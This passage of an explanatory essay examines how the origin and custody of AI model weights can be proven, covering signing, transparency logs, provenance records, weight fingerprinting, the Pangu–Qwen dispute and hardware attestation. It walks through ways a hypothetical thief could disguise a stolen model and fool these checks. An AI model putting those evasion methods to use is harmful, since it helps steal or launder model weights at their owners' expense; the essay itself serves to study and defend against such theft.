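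Foreign governments have their own interests in these checks. A data centre in Singapore has to obey Singapore's laws, and its customers may not want Washington to have their names. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reported that Singapore's ministries said only that they were studying the measure. C could reduce the problem by keeping the records itself and disclosing them only after a lawful request. An American scheme from 2024 instead offered faster exports to foreign data centres that passed a review in advance. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the review might cover their customers, and that the host country had to promise to keep the technology safe. Such a scheme concentrates the checking on fewer companies, but the value of each approval gives applicants a reason to lie.

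The most serious doubt is whether the checks work on people willing to lie. A front company with a real address and a real director would probably pass an identity check, and if the charges against Shao are true, his companies did something similar. A false answer at least gives prosecutors another crime to charge. C could also compare the customer's answers with evidence the customer didn't write, such as the source of its payments.

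None of this would necessarily catch F. If F is based in France, has French owners and tells the truth about both, it can rent chips from C and run its copy of M on them. The rules require C to find out where its customers come from, but not whether they have a right to the models they run.

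## What do signatures and provenance records prove about a model file?

Suppose C is more careful than the rules require and asks F where its copy of M came from. F could send a digital signature and a signed history of the file. Software companies have used both for years, and since 2025 several groups have adapted them to AI models.

### Signing a model, step by step

The main format is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. Engineers at Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer introduced it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). To sign and deliver M this way, A and the recipient would go through five steps:

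1. **Hash each file.** M consists of many weight files, along with the settings and other files needed to run them. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends separate hashes for the files of a large model, because computers can calculate them in parallel.
2. **List the hashes in a manifest.** Each entry gives the path to a file and the file's hash, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains.
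3. **Sign the manifest.** One signature covers the whole model. A stores it in a separate file, so the weights don't change.
4. **Publish the record.** A can enter the signature in a transparency log, a public list that people can add to but can't quietly alter.
5. **Verify on receipt.** E checks that the signature comes from the signer it expected, recalculates the hashes from the files on its own disk and compares them with the manifest. A single mismatch means that the check fails.

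In the last step, E has to know which signer to expect. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* tells users to check for one particular IBM email address. *Caleta* (2026) makes the same point about hashes, which are only as trustworthy as the way the user obtained them. If F's website supplies both an altered model and its hash, the two will match. A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed, as Nesbitt (2026) writes in *Signing is for the bad days*, but not that it was ever the right file.

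Signing keys can leak, so OMS's designers recommend Sigstore, a free service that avoids long-lived keys. An engineer at A logs in with an ordinary work account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the account to a new key for about ten minutes. The engineer's software signs the manifest and then deletes the key. A timestamp or log entry later shows that the signing happened within those ten minutes.

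*No, not RSA-2048* describes a way around the time limit that the security company Chainguard found in November 2026. Sigstore accepted a defective kind of key for which one fixed signature is valid on every message. Because of how Sigstore handled timestamps, someone who stole one login token could have kept signing new files long after the certificate expired. Sigstore's maintainers fixed the flaw on 22 November, the day Chainguard reported it.

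### How a log exposes a changed record

A transparency log combines the hashes of its records in pairs, then repeats the process with the results until one hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root.

Suppose a log holds four records with the hashes 12, 45, 71 and 30, and the third record is A's signature on M. Real hashes have about 77 digits, but two are enough to show the method. We combine a pair by multiplying the left number by 3 and the right number by 7, adding the products, and keeping the last two digits.

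| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | 3 × 12 + 7 × 45 = 351 | 51 |
| Second pair | 3 × 71 + 7 × 30 = 423 | 23 |
| Root | 3 × 51 + 7 × 23 = 314 | 14 |

The log's operator publishes the root, 14. If somebody later alters the second record and its hash becomes 46, the first pair gives 58 and the root becomes 35. Anyone who wrote down 14 will notice the change. With two-digit hashes, a forger could easily find another record with the same hash, but nobody knows how to do this with the hashes that real logs use.

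E can confirm that A's record is in the log without downloading the other records. The operator sends E the numbers 30 and 51. E combines 71 with 30 to get 23, then 51 with 23 to get 14. In a log of a million records, E would need only about twenty numbers.

New records can be added to the log in a way that lets people check that the old ones are still there. If the next four records have a root of 60, the new root is 3 × 14 + 7 × 60 = 462, which shortens to 62. Someone who kept the old root, 14, can ask for the 60 and check that combining the two gives 62. If the operator had removed one of the first four records, the result would not match the new root.

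A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show one to A and the other to E. Each log looks consistent on its own, so A and E will discover the trick only if they compare roots or rely on somebody who does. Google's claim that Sigstore's public log makes such attacks impossible is therefore too strong.

The log is most useful to A for detecting unauthorized signatures. If a thief signs a file with an A engineer's account and E requires a log entry, the thief has to publish the signature where A can see it, though A will notice only if it checks the log. The entry contains hashes instead of the weights, so A can log M without revealing them.

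### Recording how a model was made

A signature on a finished model doesn't show how the model was made. Build provenance is a signed record of that history, including which files went into the result. SLSA, a security framework for software, specifies what the record should contain. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists the record's contents as the identity of the system that built the file, the instructions and settings that system used, and the hashes of the components. These records are usually written in the in-toto format.

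Suppose E fine-tunes M (trains it further on E's own data) and calls the result N. E signs a record that lists the hashes of M, the data and the training code as inputs and the hash of N as the output. Someone who receives N can find M's hash in the record, look up A's record for M and continue back from there. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes also recording the training settings, the type of chip, the start and end times and a hash of the training logs.

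CoSAI divides such statements into those about what a file contains, how somebody made it, and what properties it has, such as a test score. Each one ends with some version of "as attested by identity A". Recipients decide which signers to trust, and they trust a signer less if it turns out to have lied. This gives IBM a reason to be honest, since it has a reputation to lose, but it deters F less because F can start a new company.

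*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) is the most ambitious proposal. It links the training data to the weights, any compressed version, the running service and each of its answers through a chain of records, each containing the hash of the one before. A customer of D could then check the signature on each answer to see whether it came from M, but D's software could sign a false model name unless the hardware confirmed what was running.

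The proposal is one person's draft, not a standard. Anyone can submit a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which tells readers to cite drafts only as work in progress. A sample record in the draft shows a general weakness of provenance records. In it, the developer marks all 15 million training documents as licensed, but the developer's signature proves only that the developer made this claim.

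### What current records leave out

Few developers attach signed training records to their models, according to Tan and colleagues. They add that SLSA and Sigstore, which come from ordinary software development, largely leave out where training data came from and how a model changed over time. In October 2026, Sun and Evans of Dell listed four gaps: fragmented histories, unverifiable training environments, unsigned models, and records that someone could alter without a trace.

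OMS has trouble with long histories. In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI group, explains that each signature file can hold only one claim, so a model that has gone through many changes would need dozens of files. The group wants to put all the claims in one file, but an early proposal gave each claim its own line, and somebody could delete a line. Rawlins did much the same when he showed his new lenders a summary of title that stopped before the 1851 mortgage.

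Another gap affects people who run models on their own computers. They mostly use compressed versions, which store the model's numbers less precisely and often come from someone other than the company that trained the model. The original developer's signature doesn't cover the compressed file. Whoever made that file can sign it, but someone dishonest can sign an altered file just as validly, as Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*.

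They examined the 200 most popular collections of such files on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Of the 198 that contained usable model files, none recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the compression and be sure of getting an identical file. They also tried to rebuild eight files from four of the collections, and the published information was enough for only one. When they added two missing details, about rounding in the compression software and the precision of each part of the model, they reproduced seven of the eight exactly.

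Rebuilding a file tests whether the maker's claim is true, which a signature can't do. Lawyers have no equivalent, since they can't rerun Mary's sale to Tom. Rebuilding is practical only for steps that need little computing, such as compression. Repeating A's training run would cost about as much as the original and probably wouldn't give exactly the same numbers. Rebuilding also won't reveal a flaw that the original developer planted, because a correctly made copy will have it too.

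### How many models have signatures?

Very few model updates were signed in 2023. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that 1,240 of 2.02 million updates to models on Hugging Face, or about 0.1 per cent, had signatures, and that Hugging Face could verify only 296 of those signatures. They were signatures on individual updates, an older method than OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). On Maven Central, a library of Java software that requires signatures, the share with signatures was 97 per cent.

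Some large companies have since started signing models. NVIDIA has signed all the models in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs its Granite 4.0 models, and Google's model-sharing site, Kaggle, has worked with OpenSSF on signing models automatically when people upload them. In July 2026 Maruseac was still asking other sites and the makers of AI software to adopt signing.

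One of NVIDIA's examples of a signed model is a version of Llama 3.1, which Meta developed. NVIDIA has the right to distribute it, but a user who assumed that the signer had developed the model would be wrong.

### Seals, rolls and deeds

| Land | Model file | Advantage of the digital version | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax seal | Digital signature | Nobody can move it to a different file, and checking it takes no expertise | A stolen key works as well as a stolen die |
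| Copy on the Chancery rolls | Entry in a transparency log | A search by hash won't miss it, and removing it changes the root | The entry may be false |
| Chain of deeds | Chain of signed derivations | Each record identifies the exact parent file | Descent from a parent doesn't prove permission to use it |

A transparency log would have settled two earlier disputes. With one, Henry III's clerks could not have overlooked the letters on the roll for 1265, and nobody could have suggested that the Stirling charter was on twelve missing leaves. But the clerks copied a royal grant onto the rolls because the Crown had issued it. Anyone with a suitable account can add entries to Sigstore's log, which makes it more like an American county deeds office.

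The comparison is weakest for the chain of deeds. Mary no longer had her field after she sold it to Tom, but M still exists after E makes N from it, and E can make a hundred more models from M. A record of this family tree can be completely accurate even if A never allowed any of those models. A could add a signed licence to the records, but somebody would still have to read it and decide whether it covered N.

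### F's papers

The easiest way for F to make its copy of M look legitimate is to leave A's signature in place. The signature is still valid on F's copy, but it doesn't show that A gave F the file.

F could also delete A's signature, which is in a separate file, and sign M as its own work. If C searched the log for M's hash, it would find A's earlier entry, so F would change one of the billions of numbers in the weights before signing. The altered model would behave almost identically but have a completely different hash. C would then have to compare the weights themselves, using what researchers call model fingerprints.

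CoSAI lists protecting intellectual property among the benefits of signing. It argues that if a producer signs all its models, nobody else can pass off a model as that producer's. This would not stop F from putting its own name on A's model, which is what F wants to do.

F might then write a false history in which it trained M from scratch, and include hashes of data it downloaded and code it wrote last week. Every signature would be valid. If an honest company, G, later fine-tuned F's file, it would correctly record F's model as the parent and sign the result. A buyer who checked the whole chain would find no fault. The latest signature would also come from a reputable firm, which would help F as Henry II's genuine charter helped Breamore's canons.

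Malicious files have been released with genuine provenance records. In December 2024 an attacker compromised Ultralytics, which makes image-recognition software. The first malicious releases came out of the project's own release system, so they had valid provenance records, according to Nesbitt's *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (2026). A later batch was uploaded with a leaked password-like token and had no such records, so investigators could tell the two groups apart.

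Finally, F might produce a licence with the signature of an engineer at A. If F stole the engineer's login, the signature would pass the check even though the engineer never signed. If the engineer did sign, A could answer that engineers have no authority to license its models. Sigstore's certificate ties a signature to an account, so a court would need other evidence of what the account's owner was authorised to agree to.

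### Revocation, more signers and outside witnesses

If A discovers that somebody has stolen its key, it can revoke the key. In Sharif's draft, the developer removes a stolen answer-signing key from its public list and publishes a signed notice, and users must then reject anything signed with that key. But A probably made legitimate signatures with the key before the theft. A log helps identify them because it shows which signatures came first.

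Revocation also depends on people taking failed checks seriously. On Maven Central, 24 per cent of the signatures from 2023 were invalid, nearly all because of key problems, such as keys that had expired or couldn't be found. A user who sees that many harmless failures may start to ignore them. M also runs without a signature. Maruseac hopes that software for running models will eventually refuse to load a model that fails the check, but F could use software that doesn't check.

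Requiring several signers protects against one stolen key or one dishonest employee. Five people signed the root of trust on which Sigstore's other keys depend. Sharif admits that a thief with a developer's main key could forge the whole chain of records, and proposes keeping that key in secure hardware and involving several people whenever anyone creates or uses it. Having several signers gives little protection against a false history if they all rely on the same report, as Henry II's scribes relied on Breamore's parchment.

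C would be a better second signer for A than another manager at A, because C saw part of the training directly. It could sign a record that A's job ran on C's machines from March to June and produced files with certain hashes. F could fairly object that C wants to keep A as a customer, but C would risk its other customers' trust by lying.

Outside witnesses can also keep signed copies of a log's root, so that the operator can't show different versions of the log to different people. They can check the work itself, too. Liu and Tsai propose that independent parties rebuild compressed models and publish the results in a log, where a dishonest maker couldn't quietly remove a bad result.

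Witnesses could help A most against F's claim that F trained M and A stole it. During training, A could log the hash of each checkpoint when saving it, without showing anyone the weights. In court, A would give the checkpoints to an independent expert, who would check that their hashes matched log entries made over several months before F appeared. F could invent its own checkpoints, but it could not backdate their log entries. F might still say that A had been copying its work all along, but it would then have to explain why it had no dated records of its own.

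## Can a model's origin be read from the weights themselves?

If A never logged its checkpoints, the best remaining evidence may be the models themselves. Historians had a similar problem with Breamore's charter and examined its handwriting and phrasing. The equivalent for a model is a fingerprint, a pattern in its weights or outputs that survives later changes.

Fingerprints exist because training starts from random weights. If another company trained the same design on the same data from a different random start, its model might behave much like M, but its weights would be quite different. If F instead took M and trained it further, most of M's structure would remain.

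The choice of test depends on what A can get from F, as *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. An expert with both sets of weights can compare them directly. If F sells only access to its model, A can send it prompts. If F uses the model privately to write articles, A may have only the articles.

### Comparing the numbers

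Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, a free program, compares two sets of weights in five ways. The simplest calculates the cosine similarity of corresponding layers, which is 1 for proportional lists of numbers and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Two others use the embeddings, the numbers that a model stores for each token (a word or part of a word). The fourth uses the normalisation layers, which are small and change little in later training, and the fifth uses how the overall size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last. The program combines the results into a score between 0 and 1, with 0.70 as the threshold for a common origin.

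Cisco tested the program on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models, and it got 4 of the 111 wrong. It recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or compressed model. The mistakes involved drastic changes, such as cutting a 12-layer model down to 4 layers and halving its width. All four seem to be related pairs that the program missed, which would mean it made no false matches. But 56 unrelated pairs are too few to show that false matches are rare. A program that wrongly matched 5 per cent of unrelated pairs would still have about a 6 per cent chance of making no mistakes on 56.

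F could also rearrange M's numbers in ways that leave its answers unchanged. Zhang (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, describes a method for undoing such disguises. It starts with the embeddings, because two models usually have many tokens in common. The program finds the rotation that best lines up one model's embeddings with the other's, then the simple reordering closest to that rotation, and calculates a score, c, for how well the two agree. If each embedding has n numbers, the highest possible score is n. Zhang then estimates the p-value, the probability of a match at least this good if the models were unrelated. It is at most about

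n! × e^(−c²/2)

where n! is the number of possible reorderings.

In one experiment, Zhang removed the embeddings from a small version of Qwen, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, gave it a different vocabulary and trained it again. Each embedding had 896 numbers, so c had to exceed about 102 before the formula gave any evidence of a match. After 1.6 billion tokens of training, c was 94.5 and the copy went undetected because its new embeddings were only half-trained. After 3.3 billion, c was 179.6 and the p-value had fallen to 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰. Adding random noise doesn't help a thief much either. Noise as large as the embeddings themselves cut a Llama model's score on a multiple-choice exam from 54 to 26 per cent, about what guessing would give, while c stayed above 99 per cent of its maximum.

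A p-value of 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰ rules out coincidence but not every innocent explanation. Software generates the random starting weights from a number called a seed. When Zhang trained models from the same seed on different data, the method matched them, although neither was a copy of the other. F could therefore say that it happened to use A's design, software and seed. An expert could check this with little computation by generating the starting weights from that seed and comparing them with M.

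### Matching the hidden units

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, small calculations whose order makes no difference. Swapping units 1 and 2, along with their connections, would leave the model's answers the same. The order depends on the model's random starting weights, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change it. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to test whether two models are related. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If one model descends from the other, most units pair with the unit in the same position, whereas the pairs come out in random order if the models are unrelated.

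Suppose a layer has five units, and units 1 to 5 of M pair with units 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5 of F's model. The Spearman correlation measures how well the two orders agree. For h units, it is

1 − 6 × (sum of the squared differences) ÷ (h × (h² − 1))

Only two units are out of place, each by one, so the squared differences in rank add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.9. This is weak evidence, because even a perfect match of five units has a 1 in 120 chance of occurring by luck. The full test can give much stronger evidence, because a layer of Llama 3.1-8B has 14,336 units and the test combines the p-values from all the layers.

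The researchers compared 21 models of the same design, which make 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs gave extremely small p-values. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used in Llama 2's original training. The test also matched Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2. It did not match two models they had trained on the same data from different random starts, so similar training alone doesn't produce a match.

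F could defeat this version by shuffling the units, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second version that uses two separate tables of weights feeding each unit. F has to shuffle both tables the same way or the model breaks. The test pairs up the units once with each table and checks whether the two pairings agree. It has no mathematical guarantee, but on 141 pairs of unrelated models its results were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. It still worked when the researchers retrained any one layer's units from scratch. They didn't test retraining every layer, which would cost a thief more and risk damaging the model.

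### Traces of the training order

If F won't hand over its weights, A can try a test that needs only the model's answers. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes one, named after the palimpsest, a reused parchment on which the old writing still shows. Later training partly overwrites what a model memorised earlier, so models usually give slightly higher probabilities to texts that came late in their training.

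The test requires A to have a training transcript, a record of which texts M trained on and in what order. A takes a sample of these texts, measures the probability that F's model assigns to each, and calculates the Spearman correlation between the probabilities and the texts' positions in the transcript. If A shuffled the texts randomly and F's model is unrelated, any correlation is due to chance, even if F trained on the same texts.

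The correlations are usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. With a hundred texts, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.1, so a result of 0.01 would mean nothing. With a million, chance produces only about 0.001, so 0.01 is very strong evidence.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of models with public training data. The test gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six. Three of the weakest results came from models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also worked on an OLMo model after another 2.3 trillion tokens of training, but it needed 256 million tokens of queries to reach a p-value below 10⁻⁴. It also revealed an apparent error in the documentation of one Pythia model. The documentation names a dataset with the duplicates removed, but the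 test matched the model to the version that still had them, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

Many commercial services return only text, without probabilities. A can estimate the probabilities from the text, and rough estimates were good enough in the experiments. The test is much weaker if A can't choose the prompts and has only F's articles. With 640,000 tokens of text from a Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.3, which is no evidence, and it took 6.4 million tokens to reach 0.002. Another version repeats the last part of A's training with the texts in a different order, then checks whether F's articles fit the original M better than they fit the retrained models. It worked on as few as 320 tokens from very small models, but failed once the suspect had fine-tuned its copy on about 1 per cent as many documents as the original training used.

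Without a transcript, A can only compare how the two models behave. Nikolic and colleagues published a test in 2025 that gives both models the same prompts and checks whether they agree more often than unrelated models do. In *Witness Overlap* (2026), the test missed 14 of 160 related pairs and wrongly matched one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

Behaviour is a less reliable clue than weights, however. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independent models with similar training data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant. In *TokenPrint* (2026), training one model on another's answers moved its behaviour closer to that model's, although they shared no weights. *Stemma* (2026), another output test, assumes that the suspect isn't trying to evade it. But F could learn to recognise A's test prompts and send them to a different model.

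### A hundred false accusations

Suppose a test wrongly matches 1 per cent of unrelated pairs. If a developer uses it to compare its model with 10,000 unrelated ones, it will produce about 100 false matches. If there are also 20 real copies and the test catches them all, the developer will have about 120 matches, and five out of six will be wrong. Searching all of the more than two million models on Hugging Face would produce far more false matches.

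| Share of unrelated pairs wrongly matched | False matches in 10,000 pairs | False matches in 2 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 100 | 20,000 |
| 1 in 2,400, as in *Witness Overlap* | 4 | 833 |
| 1 in 100 million, a p-value of 10⁻⁸ | 0.0001 | 0.02 |

Only tests with trustworthy p-values can use a threshold as strict as the one in the last row. The error rate of a score like Cisco's 0.70 is known only for the pairs someone has tested.

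Cisco's Model Provenance Constitution, which defines when two models count as related, tells users to treat doubtful pairs as unrelated. Cisco reasons that a false match can immediately lead to an accusation of breaking a licence or a security warning to customers, whereas it expects later checks, such as licence audits and manual reviews, to catch a related model that the test missed.

This makes sense for a public tool, as long as somebody does the later checks. A government looking for a stolen model with dangerous abilities might reasonably investigate a hundred false leads in private instead. Another organization could do the same by using a low threshold to decide which models to examine and a very high one to decide whether to accuse anyone.

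The error rate also depends on which models count as related. Cisco counts a model as a descendant if it learned from another model's answers, whereas Zhu and colleagues count the two as independent. A match between two such models could therefore be correct under Cisco's definition and a false alarm under Zhu and colleagues' definition.

### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. A few days later, a group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had made the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by "upcycling", which means copying parts of an ordinary model into a larger one with many specialised sections, then training it further.

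The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* by Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), compares models using the standard deviation of their weights, a simple measure of how widely the numbers vary. The researchers calculated it for four tables of weights in every layer, which gave four curves for each model, running from the first layer to the last. They then rescaled the curves and calculated how closely those of different models matched. For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the four correlations ranged from 0.87 to 0.97 and averaged 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models they compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. A model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from an earlier Qwen also kept curves much like its parent's.

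Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied* (2025) reports the lab's statement that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model of its kind built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips. Using its own chips doesn't rule out copying, because Huawei could have continued training Qwen's weights on them. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* adds that Huawei admitted using some open-source code, which it said was properly licensed and marked. Somebody had by then deleted HonestAGI's anonymous post from GitHub. The deletion looks odd but matters little, because anyone can download both models and repeat the calculation.

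A better objection is that the method reduces millions of weights in each table to a single number, discarding nearly all the detail that other tests use. Within the Qwen family, correlations reached 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues attribute to natural variation among models with similar training methods. If they are right, a company with training methods like Alibaba's might come close to 0.927 without copying anything. Twelve models are also too few to establish how often the test is wrong. Zhang compared five methods, including this one, on a standard set of models, and only Zhang's own got a perfect score.

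The match is still a good reason to investigate, especially since the two models' other layers also had similar curves, but it is far from proof. Zhang later included Pangu in a comparison of 25 models and listed its origin as unclear.

### Re-running part of the training

A developer in Huawei's position could try to prove that it trained its model from scratch. It would need its checkpoints and a complete transcript, including the training settings and random seeds. An inspector picks a checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps from there and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint. The inspector has to allow for small differences because rounding varies slightly between chips.

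Suppose A's records divide M's training into 1,000 equal intervals. Re-running 20 of them would take about 2 per cent of the compute used in the original training. If 50 intervals were false, 20 random checks would have about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one. But F might need only one false interval, in which random weights supposedly turned into a slightly altered copy of M. All the later intervals could be genuine fine-tuning, and 20 random checks would have only a 2 per cent chance of finding the false one. The inspector should therefore always re-run the first interval, which serves as the root of title, and any other in which the model suddenly improved.

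Researchers have shown that a forger could pass the checks in early proof-of-training schemes without doing the training that the records described. A false transcript could also fool the test of training order. F could collect a million texts, measure the probability that M gives to each, and list the most probable ones last, which would make the correlation look excellent. The test is valid only if A shuffled the texts before training, so A should put a hash of the order in a public log before training starts.

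Re-running also requires A to show an inspector its most valuable secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests doing the work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the secrets, but says building one would be hard.

Newer schemes try to avoid this problem with zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In principle, a developer could prove every step of training this way, but Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, say that this generally takes too much computation for large language models. Their own scheme proves only that a model is tied to a particular signed dataset, and they report that it produces a proof in less than a second. It is meant for users such as a hospital checking whether a model learned from approved records. It works the same way whether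 the developer trained the model from scratch or fine-tuned an existing one, so F could fine-tune its copy of M on an approved dataset and get a valid proof that doesn't show where F got M.

### Relatives and owners

Even a perfect match doesn't show which model came first. Zhang's method gives the same result if the two models are swapped, and Zhu and colleagues' tests can't distinguish a parent from a sibling, so F's model and M could both descend from a third model. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a shortlist of possible ancestors instead of a single name. With two real relatives among 50 candidates, its lists included both relatives 96 per cent of the time and averaged 2.1 names. To find out who copied whom, A would still need dated evidence, such as its log of checkpoints.

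Even if A uses that evidence to prove that F's model came from M, F may still have a right to use M. Alibaba, for example, released Qwen2.5-14B under a licence that lets anyone modify and redistribute it if they keep the required notices. If Huawei did build on Qwen, it could have done so legally, and its offence would have been leaving out the notices and claiming the work as its own.

Like a signed history, evidence of a model's descent does not establish that its holder has a right to it. If F stole a copy identical to E's licensed one, every test in this section would give the same result for both. To tell the licensee from the thief, a court would have to read the contracts and find out how each copy left A.

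## What can hardware attestation prove about where weights run?

A could prevent some of these arguments by controlling how it shares copies of M. It could send E an encrypted file, rather than one that will run anywhere, and release the key only to a machine that proves what it is and what software it is running. The machine proves this through remote attestation, which depends on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor.

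### How E gets the key

Suppose E has servers with Intel processors and NVIDIA AI chips in its own building. A runs a key broker, a program that holds M's decryption key and decides whether to release it. NVIDIA's documentation tells users to set up the broker in a trusted environment, so A would keep it away from E's machines. E's request then goes through five steps:

1. **The maker certifies the chip.** NVIDIA fuses a secret key into each AI chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key. Intel certifies its processors too.
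2. **The machine measures its software.** As E's server starts, the hardware hashes the software that it loads. Engineers call these hashes measurements. An NVIDIA chip's report contains 64 of them, covering things like its built-in software and settings.
3. **The broker sends a challenge.** This is a random number that the broker uses only once. Without it, E could save a good report, install different software and send the old report again.
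4. **The hardware signs a report.** The report covers the challenge, the measurements and a temporary public key that the server software has just created.
5. **The broker decides.** It checks the signatures, asks whether the makers have revoked any certificates, and compares the measurements with a list that A approved. If everything matches, it encrypts M's key so that only the software that created the temporary key can read it.

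F gains nothing by intercepting E's report and sending it to the broker, because the temporary key ensures that only E's server can open the locked key the broker sends back.

According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), NVIDIA's certificates form a chain of five that ends in a root certificate NVIDIA signed itself. The verifier discards the copy of the root that E's machine supplies and uses its own. Otherwise E could invent a root, sign a whole chain with it and pass off a simulated chip as a real one.

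Once the server has the key, E's staff can still cut the power or delete the file, but they can't read the weights if the protection works. E therefore has custody of M but much less control over it than if M were stored in an ordinary file.

This protection can run on recent chips with little loss of speed. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs with the protection on and off on one server with eight NVIDIA B200 chips. With it on, running a model was about 1 to 3 per cent slower on a well-configured system and 30 to 40 per cent slower with standard software. Training was 10 to 13 per cent slower.

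The delay comes from encrypting the traffic between chips and from sending instructions to the AI chip over an encrypted channel, which added about 12 millionths of a second per instruction. The calculations run at the same speed. One test program, which sent about 181 instructions per step, took 2.4 times as long with the protection on. Bundling the instructions cut the difference to 4 per cent. Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in low figures, and they assumed that the protection works.

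### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI in protected hardware, published an open format for A's side of this arrangement. A Weight Custody Manifest is a file that accompanies an encrypted model. As OPAQUE's Imran Siddique describes it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, the manifest identifies the weights, lists the measurements of the approved server software and specifies what evidence the hardware must supply. The model's builder and the custodian, who runs the broker, both sign it. It can also refer to an ordinary signature on the model files.

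Suppose the manifest for M approves two versions of the server software, with the measurements 4821 and 7703 (real measurements are far longer). E runs the second version and gets the key. An engineer at E then adds a line that saves the decrypted weights to a disk. This changes the measurement to 1596, which isn't on the list, so the broker refuses E's next request for the key. A harmless security fix would also change the measurement, so E would have to wait for a new manifest before installing it.

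The broker also has to know in advance which manifest to follow, because F could write its own manifest for M, approve its own software and sign everything correctly with its own keys.

E's server must renew its permission to use the key at set intervals. If it misses a renewal, it must stop answering and erase the key. A could therefore shut off M in E's building by refusing to renew, which it couldn't do with an ordinary copy. If the Pentagon had accepted such a manifest for Claude, with Anthropic in charge of renewals, Emil Michael would have been right that the company could disable the model during an operation. Customers worried about this could ask for long intervals or choose the custodian themselves, but either would weaken A's control over the weights.

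Renewal works only if the server has a reliable clock and its software follows the rule. Siddique warns that sample code marking a key as expired doesn't prove that a real server has erased the key from memory.

So far the public can test only the logic of the scheme. In OPAQUE's demonstration, the broker released a key when the measurement was on the list and refused when it wasn't. But *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the broker and the server were parts of one ordinary Python program, which made up the hardware evidence, and that the key was a placeholder that unlocked nothing. A suite of 91 other tests uses invented certificates and skips the cryptographic checks on AI chips. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on a real NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but outsiders can't confirm that from the demonstration.

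A also has to review the software it approves. Siddique points out that if an approved program has a function for exporting the weights, attestation doesn't remove it. E could use that function to copy M, and every measurement would still match.

### Which model answered?

Attestation can also help people who never hold the weights, such as D's customers. Servers often load the weights after they start, so the measurements from step 2 may not cover them. The server software can hash the weights as it loads them and put the hash in a report field reserved for the program's own data. On Intel processors this field is 64 bytes, enough for one hash, so a program with several things to record hashes them together. The hardware's signature then covers M's hash, and a customer can compare that hash with the one A published.

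*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used this method to link a safety test to a model's later answers. The auditor sends encrypted test questions to a protected machine and the developer sends its encrypted model, so neither sees the other's secrets. The machine runs the test and signs a report covering the model's hash, the test's hash and the score, which is then added to a transparency log. When a customer later sends a prompt, a protected machine checks that it has loaded the same model and returns the answer with a second report linking the model, score, prompt and answer. D's customers could use this to check that they were getting M, and that it was the version the auditor tested.

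The researchers tried it with a compressed version of Llama 3.1-8B on protected Amazon machines without AI chips. The model produced 1.84 tokens per second, against 202 on an unprotected AI chip. They report that the protected run cost 2.2 times as much as using an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as using an AI chip. The second figure looks too low, because their own prices per 100,000 tokens are $5.80 for the protected run and 12 cents for the AI chip, a ratio of about 48. The 21.7 ratio compares an unprotected processor with the AI chip. Either way, most of the extra cost came from doing without AI chips, and Asad and Grunseid's results suggest that protected AI chips would remove nearly all of it.

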